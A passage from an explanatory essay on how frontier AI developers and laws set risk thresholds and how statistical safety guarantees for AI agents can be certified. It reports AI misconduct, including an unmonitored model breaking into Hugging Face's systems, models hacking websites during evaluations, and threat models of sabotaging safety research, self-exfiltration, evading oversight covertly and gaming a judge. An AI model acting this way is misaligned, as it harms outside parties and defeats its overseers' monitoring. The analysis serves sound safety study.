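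The safeguards on each version of a model then determine who can use it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have met the threshold. Because the threshold is a sentence rather than a score, Anthropic has to judge whether the participants' numerical results meet it.

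Even a threshold with a number in it requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to a doubling of the rate of progress from before AI assistance. The evaluator METR (2026) thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But according to Mowshowitz, METR also estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Because that range includes values below and above 2, Anthropic had to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. It decided that the model had not, and Mowshowitz objects to that decision.

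The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't release a model with High capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

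In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be at the Critical level. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed it, making Astra the first OpenAI model at that level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them, without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI had meanwhile announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

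Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In February 2025 it set one at the point where a model could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025 it reworded this level to refer to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The harm-based view calculates expected harm as nεh, but Google DeepMind set no numerical limit on it. Its early-warning tests have alert thresholds that a model should reach before the level itself. A model at the level needs stronger protection against theft, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case before general release.

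### When a model is over the threshold

The argument for testing abilities works best for models that lack them. If the shop's agent can't change the account that a refund goes to, the shop doesn't need to estimate how often fraudsters will ask it to. Once the agent can change the account, the shop might require a human to approve each change. Its safety then depends on how often the human approves a fraudulent one, so the shop needs some idea of that violation probability.

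Frontier models have now crossed several thresholds, so their developers are in the shop's second position. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a way around the safeguards with very serious consequences. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts people made and how they chose them. By the rule of three, a thousand independent failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes another thousand independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

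Safeguards can also fail because nobody has switched them on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier that screens conversations for dangerous content. As a result, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons.

During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Any policy that ties safeguards to measured ability has this weakness, because an underestimate also removes the safeguard. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its more capable models.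 The monitoring requires about 20% more computing and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity.

### Safety cases at OpenAI

A developer whose model is over a capability threshold has to explain why the safeguards are good enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three arguments that safety cases for frontier AI typically use: the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has it (control), and the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment). OpenAI has given up arguing that Astra lacks dangerous hacking ability.

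In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, a goal OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

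OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, applies the idea to three stages: research, use by employees and use by the public. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in a sandbox with no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI tests the model's alignment before employees can use it, then monitors it closely in use. Before the public can use it, OpenAI adds protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment. OpenAI reviews the model before it moves to the next stage.

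The 35-second figure limits how long a dangerous run can continue after someone notices it. It doesn't measure how likely such a run is to start or to be noticed. In its governance framework, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, hacking and loss of control. It deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", which it doesn't define with a number. It also documents why it accepts the risk, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

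Safety cases can include numbers. Nuclear operators put calculated accident frequencies in theirs, alongside arguments about design and management. OpenAI could include the rates it can measure, such as how often its monitors miss a planted attack, without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe.

### Why Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2 as low risk

Anthropic comes closer to writing out a calculation. Its November rating of Mythos 5.2 updates an argument that it set out at length in August, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The argument covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might sabotage safety research, for example, or copy itself out of the company's control. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that nobody prevents. For each type of misalignment, this is

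probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm that goes unmitigated

This has the same form as the calculation in the harm-based view, but Anthropic fills in the factors with words. It treats three types of misalignment separately:

- For misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, the expected harm is "low".
- Severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that would show up across a wide range of situations, is "very unlikely".
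- For severe misalignment that nobody has noticed because it appears only in particular situations, the expected harm is again "low", though Anthropic is less confident of this.

Anthropic adds that it is likely to prevent catastrophic harm in the first and last cases, and "somewhat likely" to in the middle one. It also argues that its list of threats is sufficient and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low. According to Mowshowitz, the claims about naturally arising misalignment imply a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raised to "low" because it had become less certain. Anthropic attributes this to recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

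So the rating doesn't state a probability, and readers can't infer one from the wording. Two readers could agree with every sentence in Anthropic's argument and still arrive at very different numbers. If one takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely" to prevent harm to mean that 30% of harm is not prevented, multiplying the two gives 0.03%. If the other takes the phrases to mean 5% and 50%, the result is 2.5%, about 80 times higher.

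Anthropic could publish the range it has in mind for each factor. A defender would say that Anthropic doesn't know which reader is right and that choosing a single figure would hide this, but a range would show the uncertainty.

The argument's main weakness is that most of it relies on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, misalignment is more likely to exist unnoticed and less likely to be stopped, so two of the factors rise together. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail. The weakness is the same whether Anthropic uses words or numbers.

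Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice. In one set of evaluations, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, or roughly one for every 47,000 times they had access. Anthropic found out only from a later review prompted by events at OpenAI. He still agrees, tentatively, that the risk from Mythos 5.2 is low.

### What the laws require

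The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission can fine providers for breaches from August 2026. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice.

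Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to explain how they will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. For the main risks, they must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Estimates of the risk are optional. Signatories must also justify why using the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing and later improvements in the model.

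A signatory can therefore comply without naming a tolerance. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers by hacking ability. A Tier 1 model gives roughly the help available from public sources, or some technical help with known methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks that keep small groups from attacking on a larger scale. A Tier 3 model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general instruction.

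California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and TensorFeed notes that developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. The amended law requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

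None of these laws sets a maximum probability. California's comes closest to defining the harm, and OpenAI uses a similar definition: a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The definition quantifies the severity of the harm but describes its likelihood only as "material".

California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine gives the published promises some force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep them vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to stop at "unacceptable" risk than a promise to stop at 1%.

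### How the labs' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published the most detailed criticism of the frameworks in December 2025. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. For each of the 780 scores, they give supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two companies could both promise to prevent "severe" harm when one means ten deaths and the other means ten thousand. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often qualified the most important commitments, including those to pause development.

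Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including tolerances | 17% | 28% |

The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do. The benchmark is also based on SaferAI's own proposal, the framework by Campos and colleagues, in which a developer states a tolerance as a probability and a severity. A company that rejects that approach on principle will score badly for it. The criticism of vague words is harder to dismiss, because a framework that uses only capability thresholds still needs to state them clearly.

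Some companies have revised their policies since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade but ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its broader set of evaluations. It gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

The Frontier Model Forum set out the industry's defence in June 2025. It cites the lack of historical data and argues that a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a reactor, that the same knowledge can help develop a drug or a weapon, and that misuse involves people trying to cause harm. It also expects the frameworks to change as developers learn more. The table gives this some support. On governance, where companies can copy other industries, the best practices of all twelve combined reach 75%. On risk analysis they reach only 28%, which suggests that the methods themselves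 are missing.

That explains why a developer might not state a probability of catastrophe, but the developer could still define "severe", as OpenAI has partly done with its threshold of 50 deaths, or publish the test score that would trigger a safeguard. Neither requires an estimate of h.

Publishing the score would also make it harder to change the threshold later. In its August report, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated research and for new weapons. Mowshowitz accepts the first change but worries that the reworded weapons threshold covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts, and not other ways it could help. He expects any frontier lab to revise a threshold when a model crosses it and still seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that its thresholds miss. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. But if he is right about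 how they make those decisions, the thresholds constrain the companies less than their own judgement does.

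## Whether the guarantees hold for learned agents

So far the shop has tuned only a filter with ten settings. The agent behind the filter is a neural network with billions of parameters, and its developer trained it without any scenario program. Conditions may also change after the test, which can undermine any of these guarantees. But suppose they don't, and the agent meets the same distribution of cases in service as in testing. A guarantee then still requires that

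- the bound allows for any tuning that used the same data;
- the agent stays as it was during the test;
- the test cases are independent; and
- whoever labels the cases recognizes a violation.

Developers can account for tuning in a network of any size. Independence and labelling are much harder to get right when the agent carries out long tasks.

### Why billions of parameters defeat the bound

The exact condition for a tuned design limits the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε, where d is the number of parameters, N is the number of conversations and ε is the tolerance. The average number of heads is Nε, so N must be larger than roughly d/ε. For a network with 8 billion parameters and a tolerance of 1%, that is more than 800 billion conversations, which would take a shop with 1,000 conversations a day about two million years to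 collect. With fewer than 8 billion conversations, 8 billion heads are impossible, so the condition guarantees nothing.

Even with 800 billion conversations the theorem wouldn't apply, because training a neural network isn't a convex problem.

Large networks may still behave well on new cases. The bound has to cover the worst problem with d variables, in which every parameter could fit one awkward case and nothing else. The parameter count can't rule that out, so we need other evidence that a network generalizes.

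### Freeze the network, tune a few settings, or count the cases that matter

The simplest solution is to freeze the finished agent and test it on fresh data. The zero-failure formula doesn't contain d, so 1,375 conversations without a failure support a 1% tolerance at β = 10⁻⁶ however many parameters the agent has. The conversations must have played no part in training the agent or choosing it over other candidates. The result doesn't carry over to a changed model. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents built from language models, points out that anyone who updates or replaces the model has to estimate its failure rates again from new runs. An agent that carries memories from one customer to the next may need a new test even without an update.

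A developer can also freeze almost all of the system and tune a few final settings on the data. The shop does this when it puts a ten-setting filter after a frozen agent, and neural certificates were trained this way by optimizing only the last layer. Only the settings tuned on the certified data count towards d, so the shop needs 3,260 conversations however large the agent is. However, having only ten settings limits what the filter can correct. If it can't distinguish some of the agent's data disclosures from harmless replies, the only safe setting may block both.

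The remaining option is to train the whole policy and certify it on the same data, with a bound based on the complexity, which is the number of cases that determined the result. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2023) tests this on simulated problems such as steering a drone past obstacles. The researchers sampled 200 environments, which differed in how likely each outcome of an action was, and trained one policy to do as well as possible in the worst of them. The complexity was the number of environments in which the policy did as badly as in the worst one.

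With β = 10⁻⁵, the upper bound on the chance that the policy would do worse than its certified level in a new environment was between 15% and 52% for nine of the ten problems the algorithm finished. For the tenth, the bound was an uninformative 100%. The measured rates were between zero and about 10%.

Testing the policy on environments it was not trained on would have given a tighter bound. With 200 new environments and the certified level set at the worst result, the bound would have been 5.6%. Training on 100 of the original 200 environments and testing on the other 100 would have given a bound of 10.9%. That is still tighter than any of the reported bounds, although a policy trained on half the environments might have performed worse.

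An earlier method in the same comparison reached 5.6%, but it computes a separate policy for each environment and guarantees only that a good policy exists for a new environment. When Rickard and colleagues tested the drone in one environment with a policy computed for another, it fell short of the certified level in 75% to 80% of cases.

Counting the cases that mattered would be even harder for a large language model. Ordinary training breaks one of the conditions for the sharper non-convex bounds, because almost every example moves the parameters a little, even if the model already handles it. The developer might also have to retrain the model once per case to find out which ones mattered.

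### Testing a policy in hundreds of environments

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) shows how to run such a test in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, when each environment is uncertain. It treats a whole environment as one scenario. For a drone, an environment might be one day's weather, which affects how often the wind pushes the drone off course. The designer knows neither how the weather varies from day to day nor exactly how it affects the drone.

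They train a policy on 300 environments, freeze it, and verify it on 300 others. In each verification environment, they record up to a million simulated runs and count how often each action leads to each next state. They put a confidence interval around each frequency and calculate the lowest success rate compatible with all the intervals. This lower limit exceeds the true success rate with probability at most γ = 10⁻⁴. The smallest of the 300 limits becomes the certified level, and a violation is a new environment in which the policy's true success rate is below that level.

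If all the limits were certain to be correct, this would be a scenario program with one variable, and 300 environments would give a bound of 1.5% at 99% confidence. But the chance that all 300 are correct may be only 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 97%, which is already less than 99%. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require only K of the N limits to be correct, and they treat the others like scenarios that the designer has discarded. The bound ε is the solution of

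Σ_{i=K}^{N} C(N, i) (1 − γ)ⁱ γ^(N−i) − (1 − β) = Σ_{i=0}^{N−K} C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i)

The sum on the left is the chance that at least K limits are correct. Subtracting 1 − β gives the part of the permitted error that remains for an unlucky draw of environments. Allowing for a few wrong limits raises the bound from 1.5% to 2.7%.

They then measured the true violation rate on another 1,000 environments. The last two columns show the results of ignoring the ten worst verification environments to get a better certified level.

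| System | Certified level, nothing discarded | Bound | Measured | Bound, ten discarded | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | success at least 71.0% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | success at least 59.0% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 4.6% |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | success at least 77.7% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| Betting game | average winnings at least 30.65 | 2.7% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
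| Chain problem | average cost at most 128.0 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 7.5% | 5.4% |
| Firewire protocol (150 environments) | chance of the target event at most 19.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 14.6% | 8.1% |

Every bound held. With nothing discarded, the bounds are 5 to 14 times the measured rates, but most of that gap comes from requiring the bounds to hold with the chosen confidence. By the set-one-aside argument, the violation rate should average about 1 in 301, or 0.3%.

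The 2.7% is the maximum chance that a random environment falls below the certified 71% success rate, not the chance of a crash. In an environment that meets the certified rate, the drone may fail on up to 29% of its flights. For a single flight in a random environment, the guarantee therefore implies a success rate of at least 0.973 × 0.71, or 69%.

These systems are also small, with 7 to about 81,000 states, and the method requires knowing which states can follow which. A method in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) needs no model of the environment, so it also works when the system has continuous states. It runs the frozen policy several times on each sampled task, counts the successes, and computes a Clopper–Pearson lower limit on the success rate for that task. The user chooses the required success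 rate, and almost the same equation then turns the number of tasks that fall short into a bound.

The experiments covered four kinds of task. In one, an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. Two others use simulated robots whose mass and size vary, and in the fourth an agent has to visit or avoid zones according to written logical rules. The bridge experiment used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, at 99% confidence. The bounds held in every case when compared with results from ten million runs in each domain. The old method gave looser bounds on the bridge tasks, and it did much worse on a larger grid because it had to divide its permitted error among more transitions.

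In both papers, the environments and the outcomes within each are random, while the policy is fixed. The number of separate tasks limits the result. Under the 2026 formula, the bound on the share of bad tasks can't go below about 7% even if all 200 tasks pass, however many times the policy runs on each.

More runs per task give a more certain estimate of the success rate on that task, which matters if a customer will use the agent for the same job every day, but they don't add independent tasks. Schnitzer and colleagues note that a tester can use only one run from each task to support a claim about the next run on a new task. If a developer reports 30 attempts at each of 20 tasks, only 20 of the 600 runs therefore count as independent draws for that claim.

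### Guarantees for a single prompt

A language model gives different replies to the same prompt because it chooses each token, or word fragment, partly at random. Some guarantees cover only this randomness. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, fixes the question, the model and the automatic judge that labels violations. Before answering a customer's question, the system generates trial answers one at a time. After n of them, it compares the observed violation rate with the tolerance, using a margin of

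r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/β) / (2n) )

Mohandas presents this margin as valid at every sample size at once, so that the system can stop as soon as it has enough evidence. It can reach three verdicts:

- **Feasible:** the observed rate plus r is at most ε. The system generates one more answer and gives it to the customer.
- **Infeasible:** the observed rate minus r is above ε. The system doesn't answer.
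- **Undecided:** the system reaches its sampling limit without either result, and again it doesn't answer.

The experiment used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model, a tolerance of 40%, β = 5% and at most 40 trial answers per question.

| Questions | Feasible | Infeasible | Undecided | Average trial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 9.3 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0% | 14.7 |
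| Hard, such as questions about future events | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.1 |

The verdicts are sensible, but the printed formula can't have produced them. With a tolerance of 40%, the formula requires at least 17 trial answers to declare a question feasible, even if none is a violation, and at least 7 to declare one infeasible. The reported averages are 9.3 and 6.1, both below those minimums. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the stated guarantee performs.

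With this formula, a useful tolerance such as 1% would also require about 32,300 clean trial answers to one question, while a zero-failure test at the same confidence requires 299. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of samples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. The system also gives the customer a new answer that the judge hasn't seen. If the judge is fast enough to check every trial answer, the shop could instead return one that passed. The certificate would be more useful where checking is slow, for example if people had to review trial answers to a question that thousands of customers ask.

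In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) also fix the prompt, the model, the judge and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Their upper bounds on the chance of a harmful reply are ordinary Clopper–Pearson limits. These bounds ranged from 4% to 28%, mainly because each test was limited to 1,000 tokens, enough for roughly 11 to 95 replies.

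The lower bound, which is new, is the sum of the probabilities that the model assigns to the harmful replies found by a search. This sum can't exceed the true probability of a harmful reply, because the search can only leave harmful replies out. The lower bound therefore has no β, though it still depends on the judge. The highest lower bound was about 1.3 in a million, for a prompt and temperature where the upper bound was 10%. A result like this can show that the model exceeds a tolerance of one in a million for that prompt, but it can't show that the model meets any tolerance.

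To get a violation probability for the shop from such results, someone would have to average them over the messages customers send. If a prompt has a 10% chance of a harmful reply but makes up only one message in a million, it adds only 10⁻⁷ to that probability.

### Guarantees that average over prompts

Conformal risk control averages over prompts. The developer fixes the model and uses n held-out cases to tune a single threshold, such as the risk score above which the shop's filter blocks a reply. If the threshold would have let through k disclosures in those cases, the violation probability is at most (k + 1)/(n + 1) on average. The proof sets aside one case out of n + 1. With 99 cases and no disclosures, the shop's violation probability is at most 1% on average.

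With an unlucky sample, the shop's violation probability can still be above 1%. The chance of this can be as high as 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, and bringing it down to 5% takes 299 cases, as in the zero-failure test. Mohandas raises a different objection, that control on average guarantees little about a particular input. A filter could leak in half of all conversations about shared accounts and still meet a 1% limit if such conversations are rare enough.

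Developers can also build a limit into preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies that people prefer. In the high-confidence version, they train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. They then train the language model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit stricter than the real one. They use held-out prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the average harm score, and reject the model if the bound exceeds the real limit. The language model and harm scorer are fixed during this test and only the prompts and replies are random, so the number of parameters again doesn't matter.

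This test limits an average score, so it limits the probability of a violation only if the score can be converted into that probability. It also relies on a harm scorer that the language model was just trained against, and this may have trained the model to produce harmful replies that the scorer fails to detect.

### When the judge misses violations

Suppose the shop's judge misses 20% of disclosures but never raises a false alarm. If the true violation probability is V, the judge reports a violation with probability 0.8V. If it reports none in a test of 1,375 conversations, the test shows that 0.8V is at most 1%, so V is at most 1.25%. In general, if a judge misses a share m of violations, a certified bound of ε on reported violations becomes a bound of ε/(1 − m) on true violations.

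| Violations the judge misses | What 1,375 clean conversations support | Clean conversations needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,375 |
| 20% | 1.25% | 1,721 |
| 50% | 2% | 2,757 |
| 90% | 10% | 13,809 |

A 20% miss rate is therefore a minor problem, provided the shop knows it. To estimate it, the shop needs real disclosures that people have identified without the judge's help. If the judge misses 20 out of 100 of these, the true miss rate could be as high as 29% at 97.5% confidence. That would raise the 1.25% to 1.4%. The chance that the whole claim is false is then about 2.5%, and the one-in-a-million β from the conversations adds almost nothing to it.

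Training can make the judge's miss rate much worse. An agent might disclose data in 5% of conversations, with a judge that misses one disclosure in five. The developer trains the agent until the judge finds nothing. The training may have removed only the disclosures that the judge could detect, in which case the agent still discloses data in 1% of conversations and the judge now misses every case. The agent could then pass 13,809 conversations and appear to meet a 0.1% tolerance, although its true rate is ten times that. The shop therefore has to measure the miss rate on the trained agent's own violations, which it can find only by having people read conversations that the judge passed.

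False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean replies, a perfectly safe agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 1,375 conversations without a flag. People can fix this by reviewing the flagged replies, which is far less work than reading all the unflagged ones.

Even a judge that applies a safety rule perfectly will certify the wrong thing if the rule was mistranslated into formal language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety rules for language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

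### When one step depends on the last

An agent on a 50-step task makes each decision in light of everything it has done so far. Bensalem and colleagues list this dependence as an obstacle to any statistical guarantee for agents. It is certainly an obstacle if the tester counts steps instead of runs. Twenty-eight clean runs of 50 steps provide only 28 independent draws, which support a tolerance of 39% per run at β = 10⁻⁶. Treating the 1,400 steps as independent draws would make the same data appear to support a tolerance of 1% per step.

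If the tester counts whole runs instead, dependence within each run doesn't matter, because the zero-failure formula needs only a yes or no from each run and independence between runs. Independent draws can differ under identical conditions, as dice rolls do, so Bensalem and colleagues go too far when they argue that i.i.d. assumptions fail because identical instructions can produce different plans. Runs are independent draws if each starts from the same clean state, with its own task and its own randomness. They stop being independent if the agent keeps notes from earlier runs, or if one run changes a database that the next one reads.

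Long tasks produce few runs, so counting violations per run leaves little data. A developer who has data only about steps can split the tolerance among them, as the shop could among its rules. For a 50-step task, a 1% tolerance per run allows an average of 0.02% per step. That average must cover the situations the agent's own actions lead to, which may differ from those in a step-by-step test.

Bensalem and colleagues describe several statistical methods that tolerate some dependence within a sequence, but nobody has extended them to agents with several safeguards and runs of varying length. Dantas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about monitors that check an agent's actions as it works. The guarantees for these monitors cover only single steps or short stretches.

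Making individual steps safe doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete its task either. In one study that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handled customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues say that others need to replicate this finding.

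### When safeguards fail together

A developer who can't test for a very small violation probability may instead combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Suppose the shop adds three checks, each of which misses 10% of disclosures. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of disclosures get past all three. If the checks all use the same language model and miss the same disclosures, 10% get through. Even if only 2% of disclosures take a form that none of the checks recognizes, at least 2% will get through, 20 times the rate for independent misses, however well the checks do on the rest.

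Bensalem and colleagues consider a different arrangement, in which every layer has to work for the system to be safe. Their example is a robot in a care home. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's policies, another checks whether the robot may operate in current conditions, and a third controls its movements. They give the layers illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%.

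- If the failures never overlap, the system is safe in 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2, or 77%, of runs. This is the worst case, so it is a valid lower bound under any dependence.
- If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 78.7%.
- If the failures overlap as much as possible, it is 90%, the success rate of the weakest layer.

Overlapping failures spoil fewer runs, as with the shop's three rules, so Bensalem and colleagues say that assuming independence makes the bounds too pessimistic when layers share a model. The same assumption is far too optimistic for the shop's checks, because a leak happens only when all of them fail. A developer has to know which arrangement applies before using the argument.

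They also present an upper bound as a lower bound. The formula adds the chance that each pair of layers fails together, and in their example it gives 83.0%, while the exact formula gives 82.6%. A developer who used it to certify the robot would overstate the robot's safety. Another exact formula, which multiplies each layer's success rate given that the earlier layers succeeded, gives 85.7%. Two exact formulas can't disagree, so the illustrative inputs must be inconsistent.

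The right rates to measure are still each check's rates on the cases that got past the earlier checks. A check that catches 90% of all disclosures may catch far fewer of those that got past another check, because that check has already caught the easy ones. Bensalem and colleagues suggest making the layers less alike, for instance by basing the movement controller on a physical model that shares nothing with the language model. Using different language models helps less, since they learn from much of the same data.

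The shop can avoid the question of overlap by testing the agent and all its checks together as one frozen system, because the result already includes any dependence between them. This works as long as the tolerance is large enough to test directly.

### A decisive test for long tasks

There is good evidence that the guarantees hold for policies in simulators, because researchers have compared the bounds with much larger samples. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks carried out by language-model agents, so there were no comparable guarantees to check.

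An experiment could settle the matter. Researchers would freeze an agent and its safeguards, draw 688 different long tasks from a stated distribution, and run each task once from a clean start. If people examined the runs and found no violations, the result would support a tolerance of 1% with β = 0.1%. The researchers would then run perhaps 5,000 fresh tasks and have people examine every run the judge flagged and a large random sample of those it passed.

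The experiment would test whether anyone can meet the formula's requirements for an agent that works for hours, uses other people's systems and may do harm that nobody notices until later. The formula is a theorem, so it doesn't need testing. A violation rate clearly above 1% in the second set would be very hard to attribute to chance. Either the runs weren't independent, or the agent had changed, or the people who examined the first set had missed violations, and the records should help show which. The researchers would also have to report how many tasks the agent completed correctly, because an agent that refuses every task would pass.

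## Whether the guarantees survive distribution shift

The shop tests its agent in March, when customers mostly ask about deliveries. By December the same agent is answering questions about returns and gift cards, and the shop has opened in a second country. The March test certifies V_P, the agent's violation probability under P, the distribution of cases the test sampled. Customers experience V_Q, the agent's violation probability under Q, the distribution of cases it meets in use.

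Data from P alone can't bound V_Q, because Q could consist entirely of cases that P never produces. A guarantee can therefore survive a shift only if we assume or measure how far Q is from P.

### Two elementary bounds

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. "The agent breaks the rule" is one such event, so

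V_Q ≤ V_P + TV(P, Q)

Suppose the shop has certified a tolerance of 0.1%, and then 1% of its conversations start coming from a kind of customer that was absent from its tests. The total variation distance is 1%, so the bound on V_Q is 1.1%, eleven times the certified figure. The agent would come very close to that bound if it leaked in every conversation with these customers. Further testing on P can't help much, since the bound would still be 1% even if V_P were zero.

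The other bound uses the density ratio, which is how many times likelier a case is under Q than under P. If no case becomes more than M times likelier, then

V_Q ≤ M · V_P

because V_Q adds up the probabilities of the violating cases, and each has grown by a factor of at most M. Here more testing does help. A shop that expects M to be at most 10 and wants 0.1% in use can test to 0.01%, which takes 138,149 clean trials with β = 10⁻⁶.

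The table applies both bounds to an agent certified at 0.1%.

| What changes | Total variation bound | Density-ratio bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of conversations come from a new kind of customer | 1.1% | none |
| Conversations about shared accounts rise from 5% to 10% of the total | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Every message gains a full stop that no test message had | none | none |

The density ratio bound works well when familiar cases become more common, but it fails if Q contains cases that P did not. A designer can combine the two bounds. If a share η of deployed cases are more than M times as likely in deployment as in the test, then V_Q ≤ M · V_P + η. With M = 2 and η = 0.05%, the certified bound of 0.1% rises to 0.25%.

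### Measuring how far the cases move

Neither bound is useful when every message gains a full stop, because both treat a slightly altered message as an entirely new one. The Wasserstein distance takes the size of the alteration into account. It is the smallest average distance within pairs, over all ways of pairing each case from P with a case from Q. If distance means the number of characters changed, adding a full stop to every message moves the distribution by at most 1.

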